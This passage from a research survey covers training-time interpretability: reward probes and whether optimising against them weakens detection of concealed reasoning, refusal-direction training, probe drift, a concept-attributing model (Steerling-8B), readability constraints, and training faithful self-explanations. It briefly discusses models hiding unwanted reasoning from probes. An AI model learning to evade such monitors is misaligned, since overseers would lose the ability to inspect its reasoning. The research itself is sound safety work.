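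After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's when used to select the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim. But training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation might change this result. False factual claims are also a mild test of the objection, which mainly concerns models that conceal unwanted reasoning. The method is cheap enough to be attractive. The rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800 to compute, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having the larger model check every response.

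Bhalla and colleagues' results are also evidence for the objection. They tried to strengthen refusals of harmful requests by subtracting a refusal direction from the activations for preferred answers during training, so that the model would have to learn stronger refusals to compensate. Afterwards, the same direction had less effect on the model's behaviour. A direction recalculated from the trained model was also weaker than normal, though by less. Adding the direction to the activations for rejected answers worked better and kept the direction more usable. These results also fit Goodfire's advice to avoid working against the data.

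A probe can also stop working without any optimisation against it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes on small models fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of ordinary further training. The models still encoded the information, and a simple linear correction, fitted without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. Researchers testing for hidden reasoning therefore have to realign or retrain a probe before concluding anything from its failure.

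### A model built to attribute its outputs

Developers can also design a model so that an explanation is part of its computation. The company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights and learns to fill in masked tokens. Just before the output layer, a concept module divides the model's activations into contributions from named concepts and a remainder. The score for any possible token y, before conversion into a probability, is then exactly

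ℓ(y) = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the remainder. If "sport" contributes 3 to a score of 5, setting that contribution to zero lowers the score to 2.

Training constrains the activations that feed the output layer, using concept labels for the training texts as the reference. Guide Labs' Atlas system extracted over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled more than a trillion tokens with them. To attribute a score to an input token, the model masks that token and measures how much the score changes. Masked tokens appear in training, so the result does not depend on how the model reacts to an unnatural input. Unlike a gradient, masking also measures the effect of a large change.

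Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its benchmark results came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The concept module makes up 4% of the weights. In experiments with a thousandfold range of compute, the module reduced performance slightly. This reduction did not grow as compute increased, and the measures of interpretability improved.

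The exact sum covers only the last step of the computation and doesn't show how the model arrived at each concept's contribution. A concept can also carry information that its label leaves out, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The sum may reveal that the model relies on a shortcut, but it doesn't prevent the model from doing so.

### Keeping information readable

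Dingeto constrains activations without making the model's predictions pass through named concepts. The method adds small linear classifiers at one layer and trains them together with the model:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss.

The reference consists of facts about the text, such as which of 64 chosen words occurred recently. To lower the classifier loss, the model has to store these facts in a form that a linear probe can decode.

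The motivation was tools that describe activations in words. A second network tries to rebuild the activations from the description, and researchers take its success as a sign that the description is accurate. Dingeto changed individual claims in the descriptions from one such tool and detected an effect on the reconstruction for only about 2% of the claims. That figure is a lower bound, but it suggests that a description can score well by conveying the general topic even when its details are wrong.

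In Pythia-160M, a very small model from 2023, new probes detected the 64 words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 after this training, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without it. The language-modelling loss rose by 0.010, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero and corresponds to about 1% less probability on the correct token (own calculation). With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20. The probes could also separate true from false claims in verbal descriptions of the activations, with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 for the ordinary model.

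The new probes were an important check because, in one run with 512 words, the classifiers reached a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, and the training had made nothing more readable. Readability also fades within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers. Most importantly, the method makes information readable whether or not the model uses it. Altering the stored information barely changed the model's behaviour, so reading it would not explain why the model produced an output.

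### Training a model to describe its own reasons

The reference explanation can also come from the model's own behaviour. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) trains a model to name the word that determined its answer. It replaces each word of a text with a placeholder and measures how much the probability of the model's answer falls. The word with the largest effect becomes the correct explanation for training, even when the model's answer is wrong. The explanation penalties in earlier sections try to change the model's reasons to fit an explanation, whereas this method tries to make the model report its reasons accurately. It could therefore make a bad reason visible without removing it.

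The models were the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Tulu-2, an open model from 2023. They learned to name the most influential word, to remove it, or to change one word so that their answer would change. An explanation counted as faithful if editing the text accordingly changed the answer. The table shows what percentage of the larger model's explanations were faithful before and after training.

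| Explanation | Sentiment | Whether one sentence follows from another | News topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Remove the word | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Change a word | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Training on the correct task labels instead of explanations brought little or no improvement, so the gains depended on the explanations. Learning to name the influential word in sentiment texts also helped the model remove or change the right words in those texts, and it raised the scores for naming influential words on the other two tasks by 7.2 and 4.4 points. The ability to remove or change the right words transferred poorly to new tasks.

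The scores for naming words are low partly because the test removes only one word, which often isn't enough to change an answer. Even the explanations used for training passed only 30.4% of the time on sentiment texts. Doi and colleagues write that training did not significantly reduce accuracy, but after the larger model learned to name influential words in news texts, its accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5% to 59.7%. A less certain model may change its answers more easily, so some of the improvement on that task may not come from better explanations.
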